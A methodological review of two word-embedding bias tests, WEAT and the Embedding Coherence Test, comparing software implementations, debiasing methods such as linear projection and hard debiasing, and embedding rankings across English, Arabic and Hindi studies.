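The fastText results barely changed between runs, while one word2vec result nearly doubled. With only three runs, the real spread is probably wider. The differences between algorithms are larger. The disease test even changes sign from one algorithm to another, and fastText gives almost exactly the same negative result each time. A score can therefore be repeatable and still depend heavily on the algorithm that produced the vectors.

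Du and colleagues trained 32 versions of each embedding and found that most words' gender scores were acceptably repeatable. A tester who trains an embedding can repeat the training, say, five or ten times and report the range of d and ECT. Scores from a ready-made embedding also depend partly on chance, because the embedding is the result of one random run.

### Comparing the software

Badilla and colleagues compare WEFE with three other libraries and judge it the most complete, but they leave out three tools that also offer both tests: the R package sweater, AllenNLP, and DebIE, a web platform from Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *DEBIE*. The four tools use conflicting names for the word lists in ECT:

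| Tool | Averaged sets | Ranked words | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEFE | Two target sets | One attribute set | Drops missing words silently |
| sweater | Two attribute sets | One target set | Reverses WEFE's labels |
| AllenNLP | Two target sets | One attribute set | Takes vectors, so the user must look up the words |
| DebIE | Two target sets | Two attribute sets, merged | May average the concept words |

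Because sweater's *ect* function and WEFE use opposite labels for the word lists, a user moving a test from one to the other should match the lists by their contents. Mixing them up is usually easy to notice, because one function takes two target sets and the other takes only one.

The mistake is easier to miss in DebIE. It includes the ten original WEAT tests and applies ECT to the same four lists in each, averaging each target set and ranking the merged attribute sets. For male and female names with career and family words, this gives the original form of ECT with 16 ranked words. For mathematics and arts with male and female terms, however, it averages the concept words and ranks the gendered words, so two tests in the same menu use different versions of ECT. DebIE also lists old people's names before young people's, the reverse of the original order, which flips the sign of the WEAT result.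 Its built-in embeddings contain only the 200,000 most frequent words, so rare names may be missing.

Tools also label WEAT scores differently. Friedrich and colleagues use "effect size" for the sum of associations without dividing by the standard deviation, so their number isn't d and isn't capped at 2. The AllenNLP documentation describes its score as the "unlikelihood" of there being no difference, which sounds more like a p-value, and gives typical values of about -1 to 1. If the score is d, that range is misleading, since all ten of the original GloVe results were above 1.

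Running WEAT with one word in each target set shows whether a program returns d and which standard deviation it uses. A result of 2 or -2 means it uses the population standard deviation, and 1.41 or -1.41 means it uses the sample version. Any other number means the program isn't returning d. The programming language suggests which version to expect but doesn't guarantee it. By default, NumPy's standard deviation function uses the population version, while R's uses the sample version.

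### What to report

*Bad Seeds* calls for better documentation, and its authors had struggled to find other researchers' word lists. But when van der Togt and colleagues tried to reproduce the paper, its original code wasn't available and it left out some training settings. They recovered most of the results after a long correspondence with one of its authors, although they never matched the vocabulary sizes.

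For either test, a reproducible report needs to state:

- the exact embedding file, or the training text, algorithm, settings and number of runs;
- every word list in full, after removing missing words, with its source and the reason for choosing it;
- which lists hold the group words, and how frequent the words in each list are;
- any changes to capitalisation, vector length or the embedding as a whole;
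- the software, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults.

A WEAT report should also give the difference between the mean associations, the effect size d, the type of standard deviation used to calculate d, the p-value and the number of random splits. An ECT report should specify which lists the tester averaged, how many words were ranked, and whether the score compares two groups or the same embedding before and after debiasing.

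## Judging a debiasing method with both tests

Dev and Phillips ran both WEAT and ECT on eight altered versions of one embedding, a 300-dimensional GloVe model of the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. Linear projection, the method they recommend, raised the ECT score almost to 1 but lowered the WEAT score by only about a quarter.

### The methods they compared

Most of the methods need a bias direction. Dev and Phillips compute one as the direction that best fits the difference vectors of pairs such as ("man", "woman"). They compute another by subtracting the mean vector of ten male names from the mean vector of ten female names. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.809, so they are about 36 degrees apart.

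- **Hard debiasing**, the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, removes the bias direction only from words classed as gender-neutral. It also moves pairs such as "man" and "woman" so that both are equally close to every neutral word. Crowdworkers, dictionary definitions and a classifier decide which words are neutral.
- **Swapping words in the text** happens before training. A program goes through the text and replaces words from a list of 75 pairs with their partners, so "he was a doctor" may become "she was a doctor". Dev and Phillips tried swapping with probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
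- **Subtraction** takes the bias direction, a vector of length 1, away from every word vector.
- **Linear projection**, their main method, replaces each vector w with w' = w - (w·v)v, where v is the bias direction.

### The results

The figures below come from the preprint. The last column gives accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions, as a check that the embedding still works.

| Version | ECT, word pairs | ECT, names | WEAT (d) | Analogy accuracy |
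|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.798 | 0.832 | 1.623 | 0.623 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.917 | 0.968 | 1.221 | 0.561 |
| Swapping, probability 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.714 | 1.164 | 0.565 |
| Swapping, probability 0.75 | 0.984 | 0.662 | 1.09 | 0.561 |
| Swapping, probability 1 | 0.683 | 0.587 | 1.03 | 0.321 |
| Subtraction, word-pair direction | 0.963 | 0.923 | 1.427 | 0.538 |
| Subtraction, name direction | 0.936 | 0.966 | 1.440 | 0.565 |
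| Projection, word-pair direction | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.233 | 0.565 |
| Projection, name direction | 0.943 | 0.999 | 1.219 | 0.584 |

If the two tests ranked the versions by bias in the same order, the rank correlation between d and ECT would be -1. Across the nine rows, it is -0.10 for ECT on word pairs and +0.47 for ECT on names. With nine rows, the standard error is about 0.35 near zero, so neither value is clearly different from 0, but both are far from -1. The rank correlation between the two ECT columns is only 0.03, so changing the group words can matter as much as changing the test.

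Much of the conflict comes from the three swapping rows. Without them, the correlation between d and ECT is -0.37 for word pairs and -0.83 for names. Dev and Phillips weren't surprised that swapping didn't improve the score on names, since it leaves names unchanged.

The row for swapping with probability 1 has the best WEAT score and the worst ECT scores, but it is hard to interpret. Swapping every listed word is almost the same as renaming the words, because each one except "lady", which has two partners, trades places with one other, and the co-occurrence counts stay the same under the new names. "She" should therefore get roughly the old vector of "he", and "john" should keep its own. ECT should change only slightly, because a few professions such as "poet" trade places with rare feminine forms. WEAT should change sign if its group words were swapped, or stay near 1.6 if they were names.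 Instead, WEAT's d fell to 1.03, ECT on names fell to 0.587, and analogy accuracy dropped by almost half. The embedding probably differed in some other way, perhaps in its training, so this row is weak evidence about either test.

Dev and Phillips also conclude that projection works better than hard debiasing. With the word-pair direction, projection scores higher on ECT with word pairs (0.996 against 0.917), but hard debiasing scores higher with names (0.968 against 0.935), and their WEAT scores are almost equal. Hard debiasing is also designed to let words like "actress" keep their gender, which lowers its ECT score. Projection has a clearer lead on the Embedding Quality Test (0.283 against 0.145).

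### Why projection can guarantee a perfect ECT score

Let m be the mean vector of the male words and f the mean vector of the female words, and let the bias direction be the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{f-m}{\|f-m\|}$$

Projection is a linear operation, so the mean of the projected vectors is the projection of their mean. The difference between the two means after projection is

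$$f'-m' = (f-m) - \big[(f-m)\cdot v\big]\,v = (f-m) - \|f-m\|\,v = 0$$

For example, if m = (4, 3) and f = (2, 5), both means become (3.5, 3.5). Each profession then has the same cosine with both means, so the two rankings are identical and ECT equals 1. This is true for any embedding and any list of ranked words, even if the vectors are random. The only exceptions are that rounding errors can disturb the ranks, and the means can separate again if the tester rescales the individual vectors after projecting.

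The score of 0.999 for projection with the name direction was therefore almost certain in advance, because Dev and Phillips built that direction from the names they used in the test. The 0.996 for word pairs was nearly as predictable, since the direction that best fits the pair differences is usually close to their average. *VERB*, which Dev and Phillips co-wrote, acknowledges that a direction built from the test's own words would give the optimal ECT score of 1, and warns against testing on the words used for debiasing.

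The test is fairer when it uses different group words from those that define the direction. Projection with the name direction raised ECT on word pairs from 0.798 to 0.943, and projection with the word-pair direction raised ECT on names from 0.832 to 0.935. These increases closed about 72% and 61% of the gap to 1, so projection generalises beyond the words that define the direction, though less well than the headline scores suggest.

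The results for subtraction are another reason for caution. Subtracting the same vector from every word doesn't change the differences between words, including the difference between the male and female means. Yet ECT on word pairs rose from 0.798 to 0.963. The increase must come from how the shift changes the angles between vectors.

### Why the WEAT score can stay high

Dev and Phillips describe their test with the gendered words as attributes. In that setup, bringing the male and female words closer together shrinks the association of every target word. This reduces both the gap between the career and family words and the standard deviation that WEAT divides it by. If projection cut the gap to 10% of its original size and the standard deviation to 13%, d would fall only from 1.62 to about 1.25. This explanation is an inference from the formula, since the paper reports d without the raw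 gap.

WEAT also understates the improvement because its scale is compressed near the top. The score falls by 24%, from 1.623 to 1.233, but the same change measured in standard deviations within each set is a fall of 44%, from about 2.8 to 1.6.

Some of the association may also lie outside the bias direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) computed principal components from gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText and removed them one at a time. Removing the first component cut "direct bias", the length of a neutral word's vector along the gender direction, to nearly zero. This is almost guaranteed, because the first component is roughly the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as further components were removed. Kresin and colleagues define their WEAT score as the difference between the two sets, without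 dividing by the standard deviation. If they calculated it that way, a shrinking denominator can't explain their result, and the first component doesn't contain all the association.

### Tests on names held out from debiasing

Projection lowered WEAT scores much further in another experiment by Dev and Phillips, which tested names with positive and negative words. They used half of the names in each group to find the bias direction and the other half for the test, and averaged the scores over three such splits.

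| Names compared | d before projection | d after projection |
|---|---|---|
| European American, African American | 1.803 | 0.425 |
| European American, Hispanic | 1.461 | 0.480 |
| Young, old | 0.915 | 0.704 |

Scores on the two ethnic comparisons fell by 76% and 67% even though the debiasing did not use the tested names. This is better evidence that projection works than any of the near-perfect ECT scores.

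The difference from the gender result may come from the choice of target words. If the names were the targets, as in the original race test, the denominator of d includes differences between individual names that are unrelated to ethnicity. Projecting out an ethnic direction leaves most of those differences in place, so d falls when the gap between the groups falls. This too is an inference, but a tester can check it by running WEAT with the targets and attributes swapped.

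The weaker result for age could come from the name lists. Each half contained only five names per group, and the old list included "amy" while the young list included "arthur".

### Attempts to repeat the results

Omrani and colleagues applied the same family of methods to another embedding, averaging over 30 samples of word pairs. For gender, hard debiasing raised ECT from 0.83 to 0.92, much as it had for Dev and Phillips. But subtraction left the score at 0.83, and linear projection gave 0.82.

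The projection result is surprising because a direction built from the test's own words should bring the score close to 1. The sampled pairs may have differed too much from the words in the test, or the software may have centred the difference vectors before computing the principal components, as many programs do by default. Centring subtracts the average difference between male and female words, which is what the method is supposed to find.

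The best scores came from partial projection, a variant by Dev and Phillips that leaves some of each word's bias component in place, with the amount depending on the rest of the word's vector. It raised ECT to 0.99 for gender and race and 0.96 for age. These scores are much higher than those for full projection, which is odd because partial projection removes less of the bias component. The likely reason is that the formula also adds the mean vector of the defining words to every word in the embedding. Adding the same component to all words tends to make the two rankings more similar, whether or not any bias has been removed.

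Another result from Omrani and colleagues supports this reading. They built directions from words for warmth and competence, without any age-related words. Full projection along these directions raised ECT for age only from 0.30 to 0.34, but partial projection raised it to 0.95. Partial projection also lowered accuracy on analogies from 0.39 to 0.29.

*VERB* compares ways of finding the bias direction, again followed by linear projection. All the directions come from first names, while the tests use other gendered words. The last column gives the share of sentence pairs that a program correctly classed as neutral in a task outside the embedding. The program has to recognise that a sentence about, say, a doctor neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence about a man or a woman.

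| Source of the direction | ECT | WEAT (d) | Share classed as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.773 | 1.587 | 0.297 |
| Main direction of variation among the names | 0.905 | 1.17 | 0.346 |
| Difference between the two means | 0.912 | 1.102 | 0.379 |
| Classifier that separates the names | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.383 |
| Search for the direction that most reduces WEAT | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.386 |

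WEAT ranks the five embeddings in the same order as the outside task, whereas ECT ranks the classifier's direction below two that did worse on the task. This favours WEAT only slightly, because the last three results on the task are within 0.007 of each other.

### Three more methods on two WEAT tests

Lauscher and colleagues compared three methods of their own on science and art words with male and female terms (WEAT test 8), and on flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words (WEAT test 1). They used synonyms and near-synonyms of the test words for debiasing and kept the original words for testing. Their methods work as follows:

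- **GBDD** is linear projection with a direction computed from every possible pairing of words across the two target sets.
- **BAM** learns a rotation that lines up one target set with the other, then averages the original and rotated embeddings.
- **DebiasNet** trains a neural network to make both target sets equally similar to the attribute words, with a penalty for moving words too far.

The target sets contain concept words, so in test 8 GBDD removes the difference between science and art rather than between men and women. The ECT scores come from the variant that averages those same target sets and ranks the attribute words. This variant favours GBDD for the reason given in the proof, although using separate words for debiasing reduces the effect. Asterisks mark non-significant values of d.

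| Embedding and method | Test 8: d | Test 8: ECT | Test 1: d | Test 1: ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, original | 1.30 | 0.735 | 1.67 | 0.462 |
| fastText, GBDD | 0.96 | 0.847 | 0.08* | 0.962 |
| fastText, BAM | 0.10* | 0.718 | 1.57 | 0.503 |
| fastText, DebiasNet | 0.05* | 0.791 | 0.18* | 0.798 |
| CBOW, original | 0.81* | -0.240 | 1.13 | 0.781 |
| CBOW, GBDD | 0.38* | 0.509 | -0.07* | 0.907 |
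| CBOW, BAM | 0.14* | 0.368 | 0.44* | 0.824 |
| CBOW, DebiasNet | 0.45* | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| GloVe, original | 1.28 | 0.841 | 1.38 | 0.762 |
| GloVe, GBDD | 0.95 | 0.897 | 0.44* | 0.924 |
| GloVe, BAM | 1.08 | 0.897 | 0.96 | 0.821 |
| GloVe, DebiasNet | 0.83* | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.776 |

For flowers and insects, GBDD scores best of the three methods on both tests in every embedding. For science and art, it has the best or joint best ECT score in every embedding but never the best WEAT score. The two tests' results differ most in fastText, where BAM cuts WEAT's d from 1.30 to 0.10 but makes the ECT score slightly worse.

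Lauscher and colleagues also tried three combinations of these methods, making seven versions of each embedding. The rank correlation between the absolute value of d and ECT, calculated from their results, is -0.85 for fastText, -0.96 for CBOW and -0.75 for GloVe on test 1. On test 8 it is +0.25, -0.88 and -0.58. The two tests therefore usually rank the versions similarly here, unlike in Dev and Phillips's study. One likely reason is that both scores come from the same four word lists.

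Lauscher and colleagues also applied what the methods had learned from English to embeddings in six other languages. The German embedding had almost no association in test 8 (d = 0.05), and BAM gave it a significant one in the opposite direction (d = -0.97). They report in their supplement that ECT rose from 0.341 to 0.415 over the same change, which would count as a small improvement if ECT were the only test. But ECT can also fall in such a reversal, as it did from 0.925 to 0.407 when DebiasNet changed d from 0.10 to -1.05 for the Italian embedding.

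### Gender that remains after debiasing

Both tests compare concept words with group words but not with each other. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that much of the bias survives in the similarities between concept words. After debiasing, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

They examined hard debiasing on word2vec and GN-GloVe, which trains GloVe to concentrate gender in one entry of each vector so that users can drop it. For each embedding, they took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words before debiasing, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the debiased vectors into two groups without using the gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on another 4,000. For professions, they correlated the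 original lean with the number of male-leaning words among the nearest neighbours.

| Check | word2vec, before and after hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original lean | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747, 0.606 | 0.820, 0.792 |

A random division would match about half of the words, so most of the information about gender remained. This is partly because projection changes the similarity between words only slightly. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.60, and a component of 0.30 each along the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their similarity only to (0.60 - 0.09)/(1 - 0.09) = 0.56. Projection leaves the other 299 dimensions untouched, and they contain most of what the two words have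 in common.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender tests from the original WEAT paper, using first names as the group words in all three because debiasing handles words like "girl" and "brother" well. All three associations were still significant in both embeddings, with p-values from practically 0 to 0.047. They did not run ECT. They also gave no effect sizes, so the results don't show how much debiasing weakened the associations.

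Despite the apparent conflict, these results are compatible with the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that projection is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. That proof defines bias by how words relate to the pairs that set the direction, whereas Gonen and Goldberg looked at how the remaining words relate to each other. A text could mention nurses equally often with "he" and "she" and still mention them mostly alongside receptionists and caregivers.

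Recovering the original lean isn't always evidence of a harmful stereotype. The male-leaning words included "teammates" and "knee_surgery", and the female-leaning ones included "sew" and "watercolors". Sports words would cluster together even in a society where men and women played equally. Gonen and Goldberg's concern is that a program screening résumés could use such words to favour men even when a résumé contains no gendered words. They didn't test such a program, but their classifier shows that the information it would need is available.

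Lauscher and colleagues adapted the clustering check in a way that makes its results harder to interpret. They clustered the science words against the art words and counted successful separation as remaining implicit bias. After BAM had reduced d to 0.10 in fastText, clustering still separated the two sets with 99.8% accuracy. However, an embedding that couldn't separate "physics" from "poetry" would be of little use, and they make a similar point about flowers and insects. A test for hidden gender bias should check whether words still cluster by the gender lean they had before debiasing, as Gonen and Goldberg did, and not whether they cluster by topic.

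## Ranking embeddings by bias with both tests

Someone choosing a ready-made embedding has to compare models that differ in algorithm and training text, not versions of one embedding before and after debiasing. If WEAT and ECT measured the same thing, they would rank the candidates in roughly the same order. *AraWEAT* (Lauscher et al., 2020) reports both scores for six Arabic embeddings on four tests, so the rankings can be compared.

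### Six Arabic embeddings

Two of the six are fastText embeddings, one trained on Modern Standard Arabic and the other on Egyptian Arabic. The other four come from AraVec, a collection of Arabic embeddings, with one for each pairing of algorithm (skip-gram or CBOW) and text source (Wikipedia or Twitter). The researchers translated the WEAT word lists with Google Translate and had a native speaker correct them. They left out the tests based on names, which are hard to translate.

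The ECT variant used here averages the two concept sets, such as maths words and arts words, and ranks the merged attribute words. Asterisks mark values that are not significant, which for ECT means the rankings do not clearly agree.

| Embedding | Flowers, insects: d | ECT | Instruments, weapons: d | ECT | Maths, arts: d | ECT | Science, arts: d | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Modern Standard | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.51* | 0.62 | -0.15* | 0.17* | 0.05* | 0.02* |
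| fastText, Egyptian | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.65* | 0.54 | 0.09* | 0.63 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 0.27* | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.22* | -0.60 | 0.13* | -0.53* |
| Skip-gram, Twitter | 1.21 | 0.27* | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.38* | 0.05* | -0.98* | 0.50* |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 0.43* | 0.91 | 1.21 | 0.53 | 0.57* | -0.35* | -0.38* | 0.26* |
| CBOW, Twitter | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.41* | 0.48* | -0.49* | 0.83 |

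If the two tests agreed fully, the rank correlation between the absolute value of d and ECT would again be -1. The correlations calculated from the table are -0.94 for flowers and insects, -0.20 for instruments and weapons, and +0.43 for both maths/arts and science/arts.

With only six embeddings, a correlation must be at least 0.89 in size to be significant at the 0.05 level, so only the first result passes. In that result, the two rankings are identical except that the two Wikipedia embeddings swap places at the top. But a good embedding should link flowers with pleasantness, and the Wikipedia embeddings may rank as "least biased" because they have poor vectors for flower and insect names.

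We can conclude very little from the result for instruments and weapons. Five of the six ECT scores lie between 0.53 and 0.62, and with about 50 ranked words, sampling error alone could produce differences of that size.

Only the gender tests matter for social bias, and none of their twelve WEAT effects is significant. Sorting sixteen target words into two sets at random gives values of d with a standard deviation of 2/√15, or 0.52. The twelve gender effects have a root mean square of 0.46, so they are about as large as chance would produce. Ranking the embeddings by these effects may just be ranking noise, in which case the two correlations of +0.43 are not evidence that the tests systematically disagree.

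The science and arts result also depends on how the tester treats negative values. Using signed values of d instead of absolute ones changes the correlation from +0.43 to -0.54. The signed ranking puts skip-gram on Twitter first, with d = -0.98, because its association goes furthest against the stereotype. This ranking is suitable for finding the embedding with the least of one particular stereotype, but not for finding the least biased embedding, since skip-gram on Twitter has the largest absolute value of the six.

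### Conclusions that change with the test

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that embeddings trained on user-generated text are, on average, no more biased than those trained on Wikipedia. For gender, the table gives four comparisons between Twitter and Wikipedia, one for each combination of two algorithms and two tests. The Twitter embedding is less biased according to ECT in all four, but has a larger absolute value of d in three.

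They also find slightly more bias in the Egyptian fastText embedding than in the Modern Standard one. Both measures support this for flowers and insects and for instruments and weapons. On both gender tests, d has a larger absolute value for the Egyptian embedding, but its ECT scores are much better (0.54 against 0.17, and 0.63 against 0.02), so ECT alone would show more gender bias in the Modern Standard embedding.

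### A low ECT score without a gender difference

Skip-gram on Wikipedia has an insignificant d of 0.22 for maths and arts but a significant ECT score of -0.60. The printed Arabic lists contain seven male and seven female words, so ECT ranks 14 words. A rough 95% interval around the score runs from -0.86 to -0.10. The gendered words closest to the maths words therefore tend to be furthest from the arts words.

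This need not be gender bias, because the variant never uses the information about which ranked words are male and which are female. Suppose four gendered words have these average similarities:

| Ranked word | Similarity to maths words | Similarity to arts words |
|---|---|---|
| he | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| she | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| sister | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| brother | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two orders are exact reverses, so ECT is -1. But the male words and the female words each have an average similarity of 0.30 to both maths and arts, so the numerator of d is 0. The rankings reflect a difference between pronouns and family terms, not between men and women. A similar difference could explain the score of -0.60, though checking would require the individual words' similarities, which the study doesn't report. The original ECT avoids this problem because it averages the male and female words separately.

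### How WEFE compares rankings

Before the library paper, Badilla and colleagues published a method in 2020 for comparing bias measures whose scores are on different scales. It replaces the scores with rankings:

1. Choose several embeddings and several sets of word lists, which they call queries.
2. Compute one measure for every embedding on every query.
3. Combine each embedding's scores into one number, for example by averaging their absolute values.
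4. Rank the embeddings by that number, from least to most biased.
5. Repeat with the other measures and calculate the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

They applied it to seven embeddings with 25 queries about gender, ethnicity and religion. They used four measures: d, the raw WEAT statistic, Relative Norm Distance (RND) and Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). They did not use ECT. RND compares how far concept words lie from the mean vectors of two groups. RNSB trains a classifier on two attribute sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, and checks how evenly it scores the group words. The correlations below, calculated from the published ranks, show how closely each of the other measures agreed with d, where 1 means full agreement.

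| Measure compared with d | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw WEAT statistic | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RNSB | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Badilla and colleagues conclude that the measures are consistent for gender but much less so for ethnicity and religion. Part of the agreement on gender comes from including word2vec both before and after hard debiasing, since most measures easily distinguish the debiased version. Without that version, the correlation between d and RND falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

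WEAT's raw statistic and its effect size, d, can rank embeddings differently. A GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and news ranks fourth of seven for gender bias on the raw statistic but last on d. The example in WEFE's *Bias Measurement* guide returns the raw statistic (0.317) as the main result and d (0.678) as a secondary value, so users of the library have to request d explicitly to rank by it.

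### Adding ECT to a ranking

Three steps of the method need care when ECT is one of the measures.

WEFE's ranking function puts the lowest score first by default, so it would rank the embedding with the lowest, and therefore worst, ECT score as the least biased. The function applies the same direction to all results, so a user who ranks WEAT and ECT together should first multiply the ECT scores by -1.

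Averaging can also go wrong. Absolute values suit WEAT because 0 is its no-bias score, but an ECT score of -0.60 is worse than 0, so ECT needs an ordinary average. The Arabic scores show how much this matters:

| Embedding | Mean absolute d | Rank | Mean ECT | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Modern Standard | 0.39 | 1 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 0.40 | 2 | 0.08 | 6 |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 0.65 | 3 | 0.34 | 4 |
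| CBOW, Twitter | 0.71 | 4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| fastText, Egyptian | 0.72 | 5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Skip-gram, Twitter | 0.86 | 6 | 0.29 | 5 |

Rank 1 is the least biased in both columns, and the two rankings have a correlation of -0.14, so they are practically unrelated. If the tester averaged absolute ECT values by mistake, skip-gram on Wikipedia would score 0.64 and move from last place to first.

The last problem is that ECT takes one list of ranked words, while a WEAT query has two lists of concept words. The 2020 method splits the query in such cases, so ECT would run once on the career words and once on the family words. This can hide the stereotype that WEAT tests for. Suppose "engineer", "captain", "nurse" and "dancer" have similarities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 to "he", and 0.40, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50 to "she". Ranking all four together gives an ECT score of -0.6. Ranking "engineer" and "captain"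 separately from "nurse" and "dancer" gives a score of 1 both times, because the order within each pair is the same for "he" and "she". Merging the concept lists before running ECT preserves the comparison between the two lists.

### Hindi and English embeddings in a translation system

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*, Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021) used WEFE to compare the embeddings inside a translation model with ready-made ones. Their WEAT score is the raw test statistic, not the effect size d.

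| Embedding | WEAT (raw) | ECT |
|---|---|---|
| English, from the translation model | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| English, word2vec trained on Google News | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Hindi, from the translation model | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Hindi, ready-made | 0.27 | 0.84 |

In both languages, WEAT scores the translation model's embedding as less biased than the ready-made one, and ECT scores it as more biased. RND ranks the two embeddings in the same order as WEAT in both languages, and RNSB ranks them in the same order as ECT. Gupta and colleagues describe the English results as "in positive agreement with each other" about the inclination of the bias. The metrics may agree on the direction of the associations, but they disagree on which embedding is more biased.

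The quality of the vectors could explain the conflict. The translation model was trained on a few million sentence pairs and the Google News embedding on 100 billion words, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the smaller corpus had too little text about science, maths and the arts. Noisy vectors tend to have weak associations with everything, which pulls the raw WEAT statistic towards 0, its score for no bias. Noise also makes the male and female rankings less alike, which pulls ECT towards 0, which indicates a lot of bias on that test. A badly trained embedding can therefore look fair on WEAT and biased on ECT even if it has the same stereotypes as a better-trained one.

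Other explanations are possible. The raw statistic also shrinks if all the cosines in an embedding are small, and the study doesn't report d, which would remove that effect. If the researchers followed the 2020 method for ECT as well, each ECT score averages rankings of one concept at a time and may not capture the contrast between, say, career and family. The Hindi lists also differ from the English ones, because some words had no Hindi equivalent and others shared a translation. Comparisons within a language are therefore safer than comparisons across all four rows.

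### Later rankings

*An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Sesari, Hort and Sarro, 2022) is the largest later comparison to include both tests. It scored 15 embeddings with WEAT, ECT and two other measures, and found fastText to be the least biased in 8 of 12 cases. That count pools all four measures, so it doesn't show how often WEAT and ECT ranked the same embedding as least biased. A sample of 15 is much better than one of six for testing whether the two rank embeddings similarly, since a rank correlation of about 0.52 would be significant.

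Sesari and colleagues also found more bias in embeddings with shorter vectors. The WEAT results in *AraWEAT* mostly fit this. In seven of eight comparisons between 100 and 300 dimensions, the absolute value of d was larger for the shorter vectors, although most effects were insignificant. But in the WEFE guide's example, which uses three GloVe embeddings trained on Twitter, d ranks the 25-dimensional embedding as least biased for gender and the 100-dimensional one as most biased. RNSB ranks the 25-dimensional embedding as most biased.

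More recent work has not settled how the two tests compare. The library paper by Badilla and colleagues (2025) contains no new ranking of embeddings, and the FCA's 2025 comparison of six embeddings did not include ECT.

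## What audits say about which test to trust

When WEAT and ECT rank the same embeddings differently, deciding which test to trust requires an outside standard. Researchers have tried two. One is a pair of embeddings whose relative bias seems clear from earlier work, and the other is the behaviour of programs that use the embeddings. In *Bias Silhouette Analysis* (2021), Maximilian Spliethöver and Henning Wachsmuth used the first standard to compare WEAT and ECT directly. The main studies of the second standard did not test ECT.

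### How Bias Silhouette Analysis works

The audit checks whether a test's score holds steady when some of the listed words are missing, and whether the score clearly separates a biased embedding from an unbiased one. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth call these properties robustness and accuracy. They measure both with the same procedure:

1. Choose either the group words or the concept words to vary.
2. Draw a few of those words at random and run the test.
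3. Add more words and run the test again, until the full list is in use. Group words go in two at a time, one from each group, and concept words six at a time.
4. Repeat the whole sequence 100 times, adding the words in a different random order each time.
5. For each list size, record the lowest, highest and mean score.

Plotted against list size, the lowest and highest scores form a band, which gives the method its name. The band narrows to a point at the right because every run ends with the same full list. Robustness is the share of the scale that the band leaves uncovered, averaged over all list sizes:

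$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{\text{average height of the band}}{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}$$

b_max and b_min are the ends of the test's scale. If the ECT scores from the 100 runs span 0.4 on average, robustness is 1 - 0.4/2 = 0.80. The same span gives 0.90 for WEAT, whose scale is twice as wide.

Accuracy compares the mean scores of the two reference embeddings. With b_0 for the no-bias value, the definition amounts to

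$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } |\mu_{\text{biased}}| - |\mu_{\text{unbiased}}|}{b_{\max} - b_0}$$

If d averages 1.2 in the biased embedding and 0.4 in the unbiased one, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8/2 = 0.70. An accuracy of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the embeddings, and a lower accuracy means it ranks them in the wrong order.

The biased reference was the GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens, which Caliskan and colleagues had also used. The unbiased reference was ConceptNet Numberbatch, which its makers had debiased. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth pooled word lists from earlier papers and dropped any word that either embedding lacked. For ethnicity, they used African American and European American names with 6,484 positive and negative words. For religion, they used Christian and Islamic terms with the same positive and negative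 words. For gender, they combined gendered words and first names with 290 professions.

They also included Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), the classifier-based measure that Chris Sweeney and Maryam Najafian introduced in 2019. Its classifier estimates the probability that each group word is negative. RNSB converts these probabilities into shares that add to 1 and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the shares are from equal. A score of 0 means no bias. If two group words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and RNSB is 0.13 (with natural logarithms). For gender, the classifier separates male from female professions instead.

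### How stable the scores were

The table gives the robustness scores, where 1 means that the choice of words made no difference.

| Bias and list varied | ECT, GloVe | ECT, Numberbatch | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, Numberbatch | RNSB, GloVe | RNSB, Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, group words | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Ethnicity, concept words | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
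| Gender, group words | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gender, concept words | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
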